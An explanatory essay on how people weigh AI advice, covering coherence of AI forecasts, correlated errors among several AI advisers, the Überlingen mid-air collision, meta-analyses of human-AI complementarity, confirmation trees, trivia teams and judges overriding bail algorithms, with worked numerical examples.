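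Knowing who won in 2020 does not seem to explain GPT-5's coherence. When it was asked about the 2028 election instead, in 100 runs without named candidates, its rate of the conjunction fallacy fell to 12.9 per cent of judgements.

Imannezhad and colleagues distinguished coherence from accuracy and tested only coherence. A forecaster who gives Trump a 55 per cent chance of winning Georgia and Biden 45 per cent is coherent, and so is one who gives them 5 and 95, because both pairs add up to 100. GPT-5 rated Trump's chance of winning Georgia an average of 10 points higher than Biden's, but Biden won the state. It favoured the eventual winner in the other five states. One miss at roughly 55 to 45 does not show that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 45 per cent chance happen often, but it does show that coherent probabilities can favour the wrong candidate.

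Making estimates coherent can nevertheless improve them. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at 80 per cent and the chance of a dry day at 40 per cent. Taking 10 points off each gives 70 and 30. If it rains, the total squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.18, and if it stays dry, it falls from 1.00 to 0.98. The corrected forecast is slightly better either way, but still bad if the day is dry. A person could use a language model to find such contradictions in their estimates, but they would need evidence about the weather to learn whether 70 per cent is too high.

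## When several advisers contradict one another

Someone who doubts an AI's answer can ask another AI or a colleague. If the advisers disagree, that person has to decide how much each opinion should count. That depends on how accurate the advisers are and whether they make their mistakes independently.

### What a split vote is worth

Suppose a person who is 70 per cent sure of a yes-or-no answer consults three AIs, each right 85 per cent of the time. If all the errors are independent, each AI that contradicts the person multiplies their odds of being right by 0.176, as in the earlier example. Each AI that agrees divides the odds by the same number, so one agreement cancels out one contradiction.

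The table shows the person's chance of being right after each possible vote. In the middle column, the AIs learned from similar data, so they give identical answers in half of all cases and make independent errors in the rest.

| Vote of the three AIs | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree with the person | 99.8% | 96% | 93% |
| Two agree, one disagrees | 93% | 93% | Cannot happen |
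| One agrees, two disagree | 29% | 29% | Cannot happen |
| All disagree | 1% | 20% | 29% |

If one AI disagreed with the person, the person's chance of being right would fall to 29 per cent. If two more AIs also disagreed but shared some of the first one's errors, it would fall only to 20 per cent, so the three count for about as much as 1.3 independent AIs.

A majority of advisers can also be misleading. If two identical AIs contradict the person and an independent one agrees with the person, the identical pair should count as one adviser. The advice is then evenly split, and the person should still be 70 per cent sure.

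Someone who knows how accurate the AIs are can look for shared errors by counting how often they disagree. Three independent AIs, each 85 per cent accurate, would disagree in 38 per cent of cases, while those in the middle column would disagree in only 19 per cent.

### Panels of one, three and five AIs

*More Isn't Always Better* compared advice from one, three and five AIs. Each of the 260 participants answered one of three questions about 50 cases: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. Each AI was right in 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 per cent. Before seeing any advice, participants were right in 64 per cent of cases on average.

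Three AIs helped slightly more than one on two tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 per cent on the dating task, or one to two more right answers out of 50. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

The majority of three independent AIs with 70 per cent accuracy would be right 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of five 84 per cent. But the AIs on these panels were decision trees, simple models that sort cases using a series of questions, and for each task they had all learned from the same 500 examples. Judging by how often participants agreed with the panels, the trees were unanimous in roughly 54 to 67 per cent of cases, whereas three independent trees would be unanimous in 37 per cent.

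Larger panels brought no improvement, and the researchers take this as a sign that participants were not simply counting votes. However, overlapping errors could also explain this, because each additional tree added less new information.

Unanimity had a much larger effect on adoption. The table shows how often participants adopted the majority's answer from a panel of three when it contradicted their own.

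| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

Participants were right to give unanimous panels more weight, since those panels were more accurate. But they were poor at telling a right majority from a wrong one. In the reoffending and dating tasks, they adopted wrong unanimous answers slightly more often than right ones. These averages are rough because each participant saw few unanimous mistakes, but they suggest that consensus made people more willing to switch without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

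Unanimity raised confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. In panels of three, one dissenter lowered it by about 0.2 points. In panels of five, one dissenter left confidence roughly unchanged, while a 3–2 split lowered it on two of the three tasks.

Some of this departs from the Bayesian benchmark. If the AIs are independent and equally accurate, a 4–1 vote provides as much evidence as a 3–0 vote, because the dissenter cancels one of the four. A 2–1 split provides as much evidence as advice from one AI, so on average it should not make a person less confident in their final answer. But if the AIs' errors overlap, they may split mainly on difficult cases, and a split would then be a good reason for doubt. Participants became more accurate after 2–1 and 4–1 votes but not after 3–2 votes. The researchers attribute this to confusion, though difficulty could also help explain it.

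### Pressure to conform

Participants may follow a majority because they think it is probably right, which psychologists call *informational conformity*, or because disagreeing feels uncomfortable, which they call *normative conformity*. To look for both, the researchers asked participants how much pressure they had felt from the AIs and whether the AIs seemed more intelligent than the participants themselves.

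The evidence for normative conformity is weak. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the pressure they felt at 1.1 to 1.6 on average, about the same for panels as for a single AI. Participants who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, and switching was related to the AIs' perceived intelligence in two of them. With 18 correlations tested, about one would appear significant by chance.

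The researchers then gave three-AI panels human faces, names and a conversational tone, and tested them with 88 more people. One participant complained that "the third agent, William, felt a bit pushy", but these features did not significantly change accuracy or how often participants switched.

An artificial majority could mislead people even without social pressure, and the researchers warn that someone could create one by copying an AI many times.

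### Agreement inside a single system

A single AI can also look like several advisers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three car experts had decided the right answers. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, made one assessment from the photographs, another from specifications such as mileage, and an overall recommendation from both. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the two assessments.

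The researchers chose the listings so that the overall recommendation was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the recommendation was right, but participants found it reassuring.

| | Only the recommendation shown | Separate assessments also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
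| Assessments agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagree: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagree: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Accuracy still rose by 3.8 percentage points when participants could see that the assessments agreed. Each participant judged eight such cars, and the AI was right about six of them on average. Participants followed it more often when they saw the agreement, which produced about 0.55 more right answers on those six cars and 0.25 fewer on the other two. The reassurance was unfounded, but the AI was more accurate than the participants, so following it more often helped them overall. If the AI had usually been wrong, following it more often would have made them less accurate.

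Visible disagreement had almost no effect. Participants may not have known how to interpret it, or may not have looked at the separate assessments. The experiment did not track whether they looked. It also did not record initial judgements, so the number of people who changed their minds is unknown.

Mishra and colleagues designed their experiment so that disagreement between advisers did not predict errors, but they note that it may do so in deployed systems. Trusting agreement could therefore be sensible outside the experiment. Their participants never learned which recommendations were wrong, so they could not discover that agreement was uninformative.

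Suppose a system's parts agree in 500 of 1,000 cases, and the system is right 85 per cent of the time when they agree and 55 per cent when they disagree. A person who is right 70 per cent of the time in both halves would get 700 cases right without the AI and 700 by always following it. If they followed it only when its parts agreed, and otherwise used their own judgement, they would get 775 right. The used-car participants could not have gained from this strategy, but they showed little sign of using it, since seeing a disagreement did not make them more likely to reject the AI's advice.

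### A second opinion from another person

A colleague is less likely than a second AI to have learned from the same data as the first, but may also be less accurate. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had 428 people decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Each review came with an AI's answer, and 15 of the 20 answers were right. Some participants also saw the answer of another online worker, who had judged the review without the AI. These workers agreed with the AI about 77, 51 or 30 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

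The second opinions made participants follow the AI less often, whether it was wrong or right. When the opinions came from the workers who agreed most with the AI, participants matched its wrong answers 12 percentage points less often but rejected its right answers 6 points more often. Over 20 reviews, that prevents about 0.6 errors and causes about 0.9. If the two effects stayed the same size, second opinions would improve accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 66 per cent of the time. The measured difference in accuracy was not significant.

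Participants seem to have paid too little attention to who was disagreeing. The published agreement rates imply that the workers who agreed most with the AI were right about 72 per cent of the time, while those who agreed least were right only about 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The AI's chance of being wrong rose from 25 to 43 per cent when the better workers disagreed with it, but only to 26 per cent when the worse workers did. Yet disagreement from the worse workers cut the odds that participants would follow a correct AI by about 60 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the better workers. Participants had not been told how accurate the workers were, but they could see how often the workers disagreed with the AI.

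Lu and colleagues showed the same opinions in a second experiment with 516 people. Telling some participants that the opinions came from another AI made no significant difference.

A third experiment, with 336 people, offered the second opinion only on request. Just over a third of participants with this option used it. The researchers matched 31 people who had consulted the better workers with similar people who did not have the option. Those who asked for opinions followed 47 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61 per cent in the matched group, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers.

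Asking for help selectively could explain this benefit, but people who choose to ask may differ from others in ways that the matching did not account for. Among everyone who had the option, under-reliance still rose and the fall in over-reliance was not significant.

### The Überlingen collision

In all these experiments, the outcome depended on one person's choice. When two people have to coordinate, each can follow a reasonable adviser and together they can still cause a disaster. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, an automated collision-avoidance system that tells one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

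| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warning of nearby traffic | TCAS warning of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller orders a descent | No order from the controller |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS instruction to climb | TCAS instruction to descend, which the crew follows |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order | Crew continues to descend |
| 21:35:10 | Crew continues to descend | TCAS instruction to descend faster |
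| 21:35:24 | TCAS instruction to climb faster | Crew continues to descend |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Only the Tupolev crew had received contradictory instructions. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

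The controller's second order seemed to confirm that decision. But he did not know about the TCAS instruction, so he was only repeating his earlier order. He was also managing two workstations alone and did not hear the Boeing crew report their descent.

Either instruction to the Tupolev could have prevented the collision if the Boeing had flown a compatible path. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended, they would have moved apart. If the Boeing had stayed level, the descending Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

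Better individual judgement does not fully solve this problem, because each crew's safe choice depends on what the other does. Suppose a controller orders each of two crews to do the opposite of what TCAS instructs. If each crew independently follows TCAS 90 per cent of the time, they will follow different advisers in 18 per cent of such encounters, and both will climb or both will descend. If one crew always follows TCAS and the other still does so 90 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 10 per cent. A fixed rule that makes each crew follow TCAS 99 per cent of the time reduces the figure to about 2 per cent.

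The Tupolev crew had no such clear rule. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The BFU listed contradictory and incomplete regulations among the causes of the accident, along with the controller's late order and the crew's decision to keep descending.

In October 2002, the investigators recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's orders, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, similarly said that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

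Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it coordinates both aircraft, whereas the controller had instructed only one. The BFU also recommended developing a way to send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, so that they would know when their own orders contradicted TCAS.

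## Complementarity: when a person and an AI together beat either alone

A person can decide better with an AI's advice than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. *Augmentation* means the person with the AI does better than the person alone. *Complementarity*, also called synergy, means the person with the AI does better than either alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 70 per cent of X-rays correctly, the software reads 85 per cent, and the radiologist using the software reads 80 per cent. The software has augmented the radiologist, but the hospital would make fewer mistakes by using the software alone.

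To achieve complementarity, the radiologist has to be right about some of the X-rays that the software gets wrong, and keep her answer on enough of them. She can do this even if she is no more accurate than the software overall.

### How conflicts decide the result

In the 1,000-case example, the person and the AI agree in 640 cases. If the person never abandons an answer that the AI confirms, those cases turn out the same however the person treats advice. The result depends on the 360 conflicts. Adopting the AI's answer gains a right answer in each of the 255 conflicts where the AI is right and loses one in each of the other 105:

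*score = 700 + 255 × share of right advice adopted − 105 × share of wrong advice adopted*

In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' self-diagnosis experiment, participants adopted the AI's answer in 45.7 per cent of conflicts. The table compares a person who adopts it at that rate, regardless of who is right, with people who resolve conflicts in other ways.

| How the person resolves conflicts | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Accuracy |
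|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Switches in 45.7% of conflicts, whoever is right | 45.7% | 45.7% | 76.9% |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Tells right from wrong advice moderately well | 84% | 50% | 86.2% |
| Resolves every conflict correctly | 100% | 0% | 95.5% |

In this case, a person needs no skill at judging advice to do better with the AI than alone. Most advice that contradicts their answer is right, so they will improve even if they switch at random. They would still improve if they adopted wrong advice twice as readily as right advice.

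To beat the AI, the score has to exceed 850. Dividing by 1,000 gives the condition:

*0.255 × share of right advice adopted − 0.105 × share of wrong advice adopted > 0.15*

A person who adopts right and wrong advice at the same rate can reach 0.15 only by adopting all of it, so they can at best match the AI. To beat it, someone who rejects all the wrong advice has to adopt more than 59 per cent of the right advice, and someone who follows half the wrong advice has to adopt more than 79 per cent.

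Overlapping errors make the condition harder to meet. In the earlier version of the example with 100 shared errors, only the AI is right in 200 cases and only the person in 50. A person who resolves every conflict correctly then reaches 90 per cent accuracy instead of 95.5. A person who never follows wrong advice has to adopt more than 75 per cent of the right advice to beat the AI. The moderately skilled person in the table would drop from 86.2 to 84.3 per cent, just below the AI, despite being no worse at judging advice.

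### Two meta-analyses, two years apart

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis of experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The researchers used AI agents to find these experiments and extract their results. The two sets of experiments barely overlap.

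Experiments measure performance in different units, such as diagnostic accuracy or essay quality, so the researchers combined the results using an *effect size* called Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples. If people working alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means people working with AI average 75.3.

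| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI compared with person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Person with AI compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

Both analyses found augmentation on average, but not complementarity. The shortfall was larger in the 2026 analysis, but this does not show that collaboration has got worse, because the margins of error overlap and the newer experiments used different tasks as well as different AI systems.

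The results behind these averages vary widely between experiments, which is known as *heterogeneity*. A standard measure, I², estimates the share of this variation that comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance. In the 2026 analysis, it was about 93 per cent for augmentation and 94 per cent for complementarity. The average shortfall of 0.35 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular hospital or office.

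In the 2024 analysis, when people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better party alone on tasks that required a choice from fixed options (g = −0.27). They did better on tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19), though this gain was not statistically significant.

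Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the first pattern with an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, still less than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. If errors were independent, resolving every conflict correctly would have beaten the better of the two by a similar margin in both tasks, about 15 points on the reviews and 14 on the birds. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI.

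People's general reluctance to switch could also explain part of the pattern. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, when advice contradicted people's own answers, they adopted it about 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent if it was wrong. At those rates, the person in the 1,000-case example would score 766, which is 84 below the AI. If the accuracies were reversed, with the person right in 850 cases and the AI in 700, the person would score 835 with advice, only 15 below their score alone. Reluctance to switch does much less harm when the person's own answer is usually right. But reluctance alone would not produce the gains in the bird task, because those gains also required people to recognise good advice.

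For generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found much more augmentation when the AI alone outperformed the person alone. They also found better results, by both standards, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in their tasks or participants.

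The comparison with the better party has its own weaknesses. Only 54 of the experiments measured the AI alone, compared with 451 that could be used to estimate augmentation, and those 54 may be unusual. Choosing the better party after seeing the results also raises the standard. If the person and the AI are equally good, chance will put one ahead, and the combination then has to beat a score inflated by luck. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the higher one will exceed the true level by about 1.7 points on average. This could explain a small shortfall, but hardly one as large as the avoidable shortfall in the hotel-review experiment.

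Automating the 2026 analysis may have introduced other errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had another company's AI model check 30 more. That model found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but both checks were small, and different models can make the same mistakes. Smaller experiments reported more augmentation, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The shortfall against the better party remained when the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, but it shrank to 0.20.

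### Letting a second person settle the conflict

If people are poor at judging advice, one solution is to combine their judgements with an AI's without showing them its advice. Berger and colleagues examined one such procedure, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides.

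The researchers used more than 41,000 existing decisions to calculate how this procedure would have performed, pairing people who had judged the same case without advice. They did not try it on new cases. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an estimated average gain of 4.45 points.

The gain came from adopting right answers that advised people tended to reject.

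| How the conflict is settled | Final answer right when the AI was right | Final answer right when the first person was right |
|---|---|---|
| The first person considers the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decides independently | 71% | 47% |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 0% |

Second people were worse at choosing the first person's answer when it was right, but the AI was right in more of the conflicts. In 1,000 typical cases from these datasets, the AI would be right in about 210 conflicts and the first person in about 130. Advised people would settle about 175 of these 340 conflicts correctly, and the tree would settle about 210 correctly.

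Always following the AI would also get 210 right, so the tree's advantage over advice doesn't prove complementarity. This calculation uses rounded averages from very different tasks, and the tree beat the AI in some of them. The tree generally narrowed the gap where advised people had done worse than the AI and increased their lead where they had done better.

On a yes-or-no question, the tree overrules the AI only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. This improves accuracy only if their agreement is better evidence than the AI's answer. In the 1,000-case example, the AI alone gets 850 right. If each person is right 70 per cent of the time and all errors are independent, they correct the AI in about 73 or 74 cases but wrongly overrule it in 76 or 77, so the tree gets 847 right. If each person is right 75 per cent of the time, the tree gets 881 right.

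This also explains the tree's failures. Berger and colleagues compared it with 16 versions of AI advice that came with explanations or other information. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three failures involved the fake hotel reviews, where a second opinion was little better than chance.

The drawback is that the tree needed a second person in 20 to 49 per cent of cases, so 1,000 cases would take between 1,200 and 1,490 human judgements. A hospital could reserve its senior doctors for the conflicts. Compared with using AI advice, low performers were 17 points more accurate in a tree where the second person was a high performer, but about 1 point less accurate where the second person was another low performer.

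Part of the tree's advantage may come from adding a person rather than from keeping judgements independent. A fairer test would also give the advised person a colleague to consult in a conflict. People might also behave differently if the tree were used in practice. A first reader who knows that an AI is checking may take less care, and a second reader will know that the case is disputed. The tree also doesn't catch mistakes that the first reader and the AI share.

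### When only people were right on 8.9 per cent of questions

A good method of settling conflicts cannot help much if people are rarely right when the AI is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for cases where people were right and the AI was wrong, using questions about general and specialist knowledge, long texts and deception. They collected answers from more than 420 members of the public and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

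On the 952 test questions used to compare methods, the majority answer from people was right 49.9 per cent of the time and the AI was right 68.9 per cent. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would therefore have given 77.8 per cent accuracy.

If people and the AI had made errors independently, people would have had more opportunities to correct the AI. They would have been right when the AI was wrong on about 15.5 per cent of questions (0.499 × 0.311 = 0.155). Some of the difference comes from pooling easy and hard subjects. In the actual results, both were wrong on about 22 per cent of questions.

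Xu and colleagues tried several rules that used the human answer when the AI was unsure or people were confident. The best rules reached 69.3 per cent accuracy, only 0.4 points above the AI alone. That is four more right answers out of 952, whereas a perfect rule would have added about 85. The AI's stated confidence was too similar for right and wrong answers to tell the two apart reliably. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance as a guide to its mistakes.

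Asking people to judge the AI's advice would also have been risky. By subtraction, the AI was right and the person wrong on about 28 per cent of questions. If people had rejected the AI's advice on more than about a third of these, they would have done worse than the AI alone, even if they had caught every AI mistake they could.

Cases where people were right and the AI wrong were more common on questions where the AI was least confident, making up about 16 per cent of responses to 122 such questions. The researchers showed other participants the AI's two most likely answers to these questions, with explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the AI's 37.7. But most of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. The 5.3-point rise on questions it had got wrong was not statistically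 significant.

The researchers also tested dividing the work, which had been associated with better results in the meta-analysis. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, people answered the parts it was unsure about, and the AI assembled a final answer. This helped with some questions that split easily into independent parts. On 17 questions about deception, however, it produced no right answers, while unaided people had got nine right. The AI had asked smaller questions about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, instead of asking whether one of the speakers was being deceptive.

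The gain of 0.4 points could easily be chance. The researchers estimated that a study of this size would detect a true effect that small only about 5 per cent of the time. The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini may have seen some of the public questions during training. The result is weak evidence of how doctors would fare with a medical AI, but it shows how small the opportunity for complementarity can be when an AI works with people who know much less about a subject.

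### Trivia teams that did achieve complementarity

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found a much better result with a similar gap in accuracy. The researchers ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, in teams of up to three people and two AIs. For one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and then discussed their final answer.

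| Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The players' first answer | 42.6% |
| An AI chosen at random from the team's two | 59.2% |
| The better AI answer on every question | 77.5% |
| Any first answer, from the players or either AI | 80.5% |
| The team's final answer | 81.4% |

The final answers were slightly more accurate than a perfect choice among the first answers. That would be impossible in the 1,000-case example, where the person must choose one of two answers. Trivia players could combine clues from several answers into a new one, and the researchers report that in 5.5 per cent of cases the players found a right answer that nobody had initially given.

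The players' first answers were right when both AIs were wrong on only about 3 per cent of questions (80.5 minus 77.5 per cent). The players contributed mostly by choosing between the AIs' answers and working out new ones.

Under-reliance was the more common error. Teams missed 3.7 per cent of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and were misled in 1.5 per cent of the cases where their first answer had been right. These figures are not directly comparable with rates based only on conflicts. Under-reliance rose to about 60 per cent when one AI repeated the players' wrong answer, even though the other AI had the right one. One AI's false confirmation can therefore lead people to keep a wrong answer while another AI's right answer is on the screen.

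Players also picked the right AI more often over the rounds when the two disagreed, up from 27.1 per cent to 87.5 per cent. They may have learned each AI's strengths from the results of earlier questions. But weaker teams did not reach the knockout rounds at the end of the tournaments, and the subjects changed from round to round, so learning may not explain the whole improvement.

Several features of the tournaments made complementarity more likely. The question writers chose subjects because people and AIs find them difficult in different ways. The players had a second discussion after seeing the AIs' answers, and no comparison group discussed the questions again without seeing those answers. The strongest AI agents answered about 80 per cent of the questions correctly, so a team that knew which one to follow might have done nearly as well without any discussion.

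The AIs led the people by similar margins, about 17 points in this experiment and 19 in Xu and colleagues', but only the trivia teams gained much. Complementarity is still possible when the AI has a large lead, if people know the subject, can examine the AI's reasons and are free to improve on its answer.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Both meta-analyses measure most decisions by averages, but a less accurate team can be the better choice if it makes fewer of the worst mistakes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a fracture. An AI misses 50 fractures and wrongly flags 100 healthy patients, so it classifies 850 patients correctly. A doctor using the AI misses 30 fractures but wrongly flags 130 healthy patients, so she classifies 840 correctly. If a missed fracture is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the AI's mistakes add up to 600 units of harm and the doctor's to 430.

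This is a reason to measure harm, but not necessarily to involve a doctor. If the software gives a probability, the hospital could also miss fewer fractures, with more false alarms, by lowering the cut-off for flagging one. The doctor contributes only if she does better than the AI would with a cut-off that gives missed fractures and false alarms the same weights. Studies that report one accuracy figure cannot show this. Berger and colleagues report results for positive and negative cases separately. Their confirmation tree detected more positive cases than advised people did in all ten datasets, but correctly cleared more negative cases in only half of them.

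Accountability is a separate reason to involve a person. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically responsible, and that European law calls for human oversight of high-stakes AI. If nobody may use the AI alone, the accuracy it would achieve by itself is unavailable, and augmentation becomes the more relevant standard. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about work that cannot be fully automated for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

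The comparison with the AI still shows how many extra mistakes the requirement causes. In the 1,000-case example, a person who switches in 45.7 per cent of conflicts regardless of who is right makes 81 more mistakes than the AI would. An organisation may accept these extra mistakes to keep someone responsible, but it could reduce them by changing the procedure. The confirmation tree, for example, ensures that at least one person has independently reached every final answer.

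People may also protect against rare failures that barely affect an average. An AI that is right in 980 of 1,000 cases could still recommend a lethal dose in one of the other 20. The intensive-care doctors in Festor and colleagues' experiment would have stopped most of the extreme doses they saw. Human review is probably a better safeguard against failures that look absurd than against plausible mistakes by an AI that is nearly always right. Average performance on ordinary cases doesn't measure how well review protects against either kind of failure.

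### Whether stronger AI leaves people less to add

As an AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes for people to correct and gives more correct advice for them to reject. The table assumes a person is right in 70 per cent of 1,000 cases, with errors independent of the AI's. The last two columns show how many more correct answers the person and the AI reach together than the better of them reaches alone. These columns use d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection, and assume the person sets the best possible threshold for accepting advice.

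| AI accuracy | Cases where only the person is right | Right advice the person can reject before falling below the AI | Gain with d′ of 1 | Gain with d′ of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 210 | 100% | 80 | 182 |
| 85% | 105 | 41% | 16 | 84 |
| 95% | 35 | 12% | Less than 1 | 24 |
| 98% | 14 | 5% | 0 | 8 |

The third column assumes that the person catches every AI mistake they can. Even then, someone working with the most accurate AI must accept 95 per cent of its correct advice to avoid doing worse than the AI alone. With moderate discrimination, the gain is almost gone when the AI is 95 per cent accurate.

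Augmentation, by contrast, increases as the AI becomes more accurate. Someone who adopts all the advice gains 150 right answers from the 85 per cent AI and 280 from the 98 per cent one. People can therefore benefit more from a better AI even as they contribute less to the result, which fits the 2026 finding that augmentation is greater when the AI performs better than the person.

An AI's accuracy also depends on what people ask it. Xu and colleagues left one set of factual questions out of their combinations because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3 per cent of it correctly. The same model was right only 19.3 per cent of the time on a set of very difficult academic questions, which left plenty of room for improvement. But members of the public were right only 12.5 per cent of the time and could add little, though specialists might have added more.

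The last column of the table shows why people with information of their own can remain useful for longer. A d′ of 3 means they can usually tell right advice from wrong. A doctor who knows a patient's history might be able to do this when the AI has only the X-ray. If the AI is given the history too, she loses that advantage unless she can learn something else the AI doesn't have, for instance by examining the patient.

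## Overriding AI recommendations in real work

Judges, loan officers and social workers often have information about a case that their AI system lacks, which may give them reason to reject its advice. An *override* is a decision in real work that departs from the AI's recommendation. A judge overrides a bail algorithm when she releases a defendant it recommended detaining. A loan officer who approves a loan as the AI recommended, but lends twice the recommended amount, has also overridden the AI.

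Employers can easily count overrides because they usually record both the recommendation and the final decision. But the count does not show whether people were right to reject the advice.

### What an override rate leaves out

People with the same override rate can get very different results. Suppose two people work through the earlier 1,000 cases, in which the AI is right 850 times, and each overrides it 105 times, a rate of 10.5 per cent. The first overrides it in all 105 conflicts where she is right and the AI is wrong, correcting every mistake she could, and finishes with 955 right answers. The second overrides it in 105 cases where it is right and finishes with 745, fewer than the 850 that always following the AI would have produced.

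People may rarely override an AI because it is accurate or because they approve its recommendations without reading them. Frequent overrides can mean that the AI is poor, that people are stubborn, or that they care about something the AI does not predict. To tell these explanations apart, an employer has to compare what happened after each override with what would have happened otherwise. In many jobs, the employer can observe only one of these outcomes because the decision prevents the other.

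### The selective-labels problem

Bail is the conditional release of an accused person before trial. The court learns whether a defendant would turn up only if the judge releases him. This is an example of the *selective-labels problem*, in which the data include outcomes only for the cases that a decision-maker let through. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) traces the indeterminate labels in bail data to these missing outcomes.

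Overrides that detain a defendant are harder to evaluate than overrides that release one, because no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court. In a hypothetical case, an algorithm recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants and detaining 200. The judge releases 50 of the 200, and 20 of them miss court. She also detains 50 of the 800. The court's records would be the same whether 5 or 30 of those 50 would have missed court. If 5 would have, her overrides led to 15 more missed appearances than the algorithm's recommendations would have. If 30 would have, her overrides prevented 10.

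Released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record can be a poor guide to how detained defendants would have behaved, because judges may act on information missing from the data. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) addresses this problem. If a judge detained a man because he announced in court that he was leaving the state, comparing him with released defendants who had similar records would make her override look worse than it was.

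### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed a quasi-experimental method for judging overrides when outcomes are only selectively observed, and applied it to bail judges in a US city. Such methods generally rely on defendants being assigned to strict and lenient judges more or less by chance, so that each judge sees a similar mix of people.

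For example, a strict judge might release 600 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 60 then miss court or commit an offence. A lenient judge might release 900 of another 1,000, of whom 150 do so. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the additional 300 people account for the additional 90 cases of misconduct, a rate of 30 per cent. Researchers still have to extrapolate to the last 100, whom neither judge releases.

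Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most made overrides that were no better than random.

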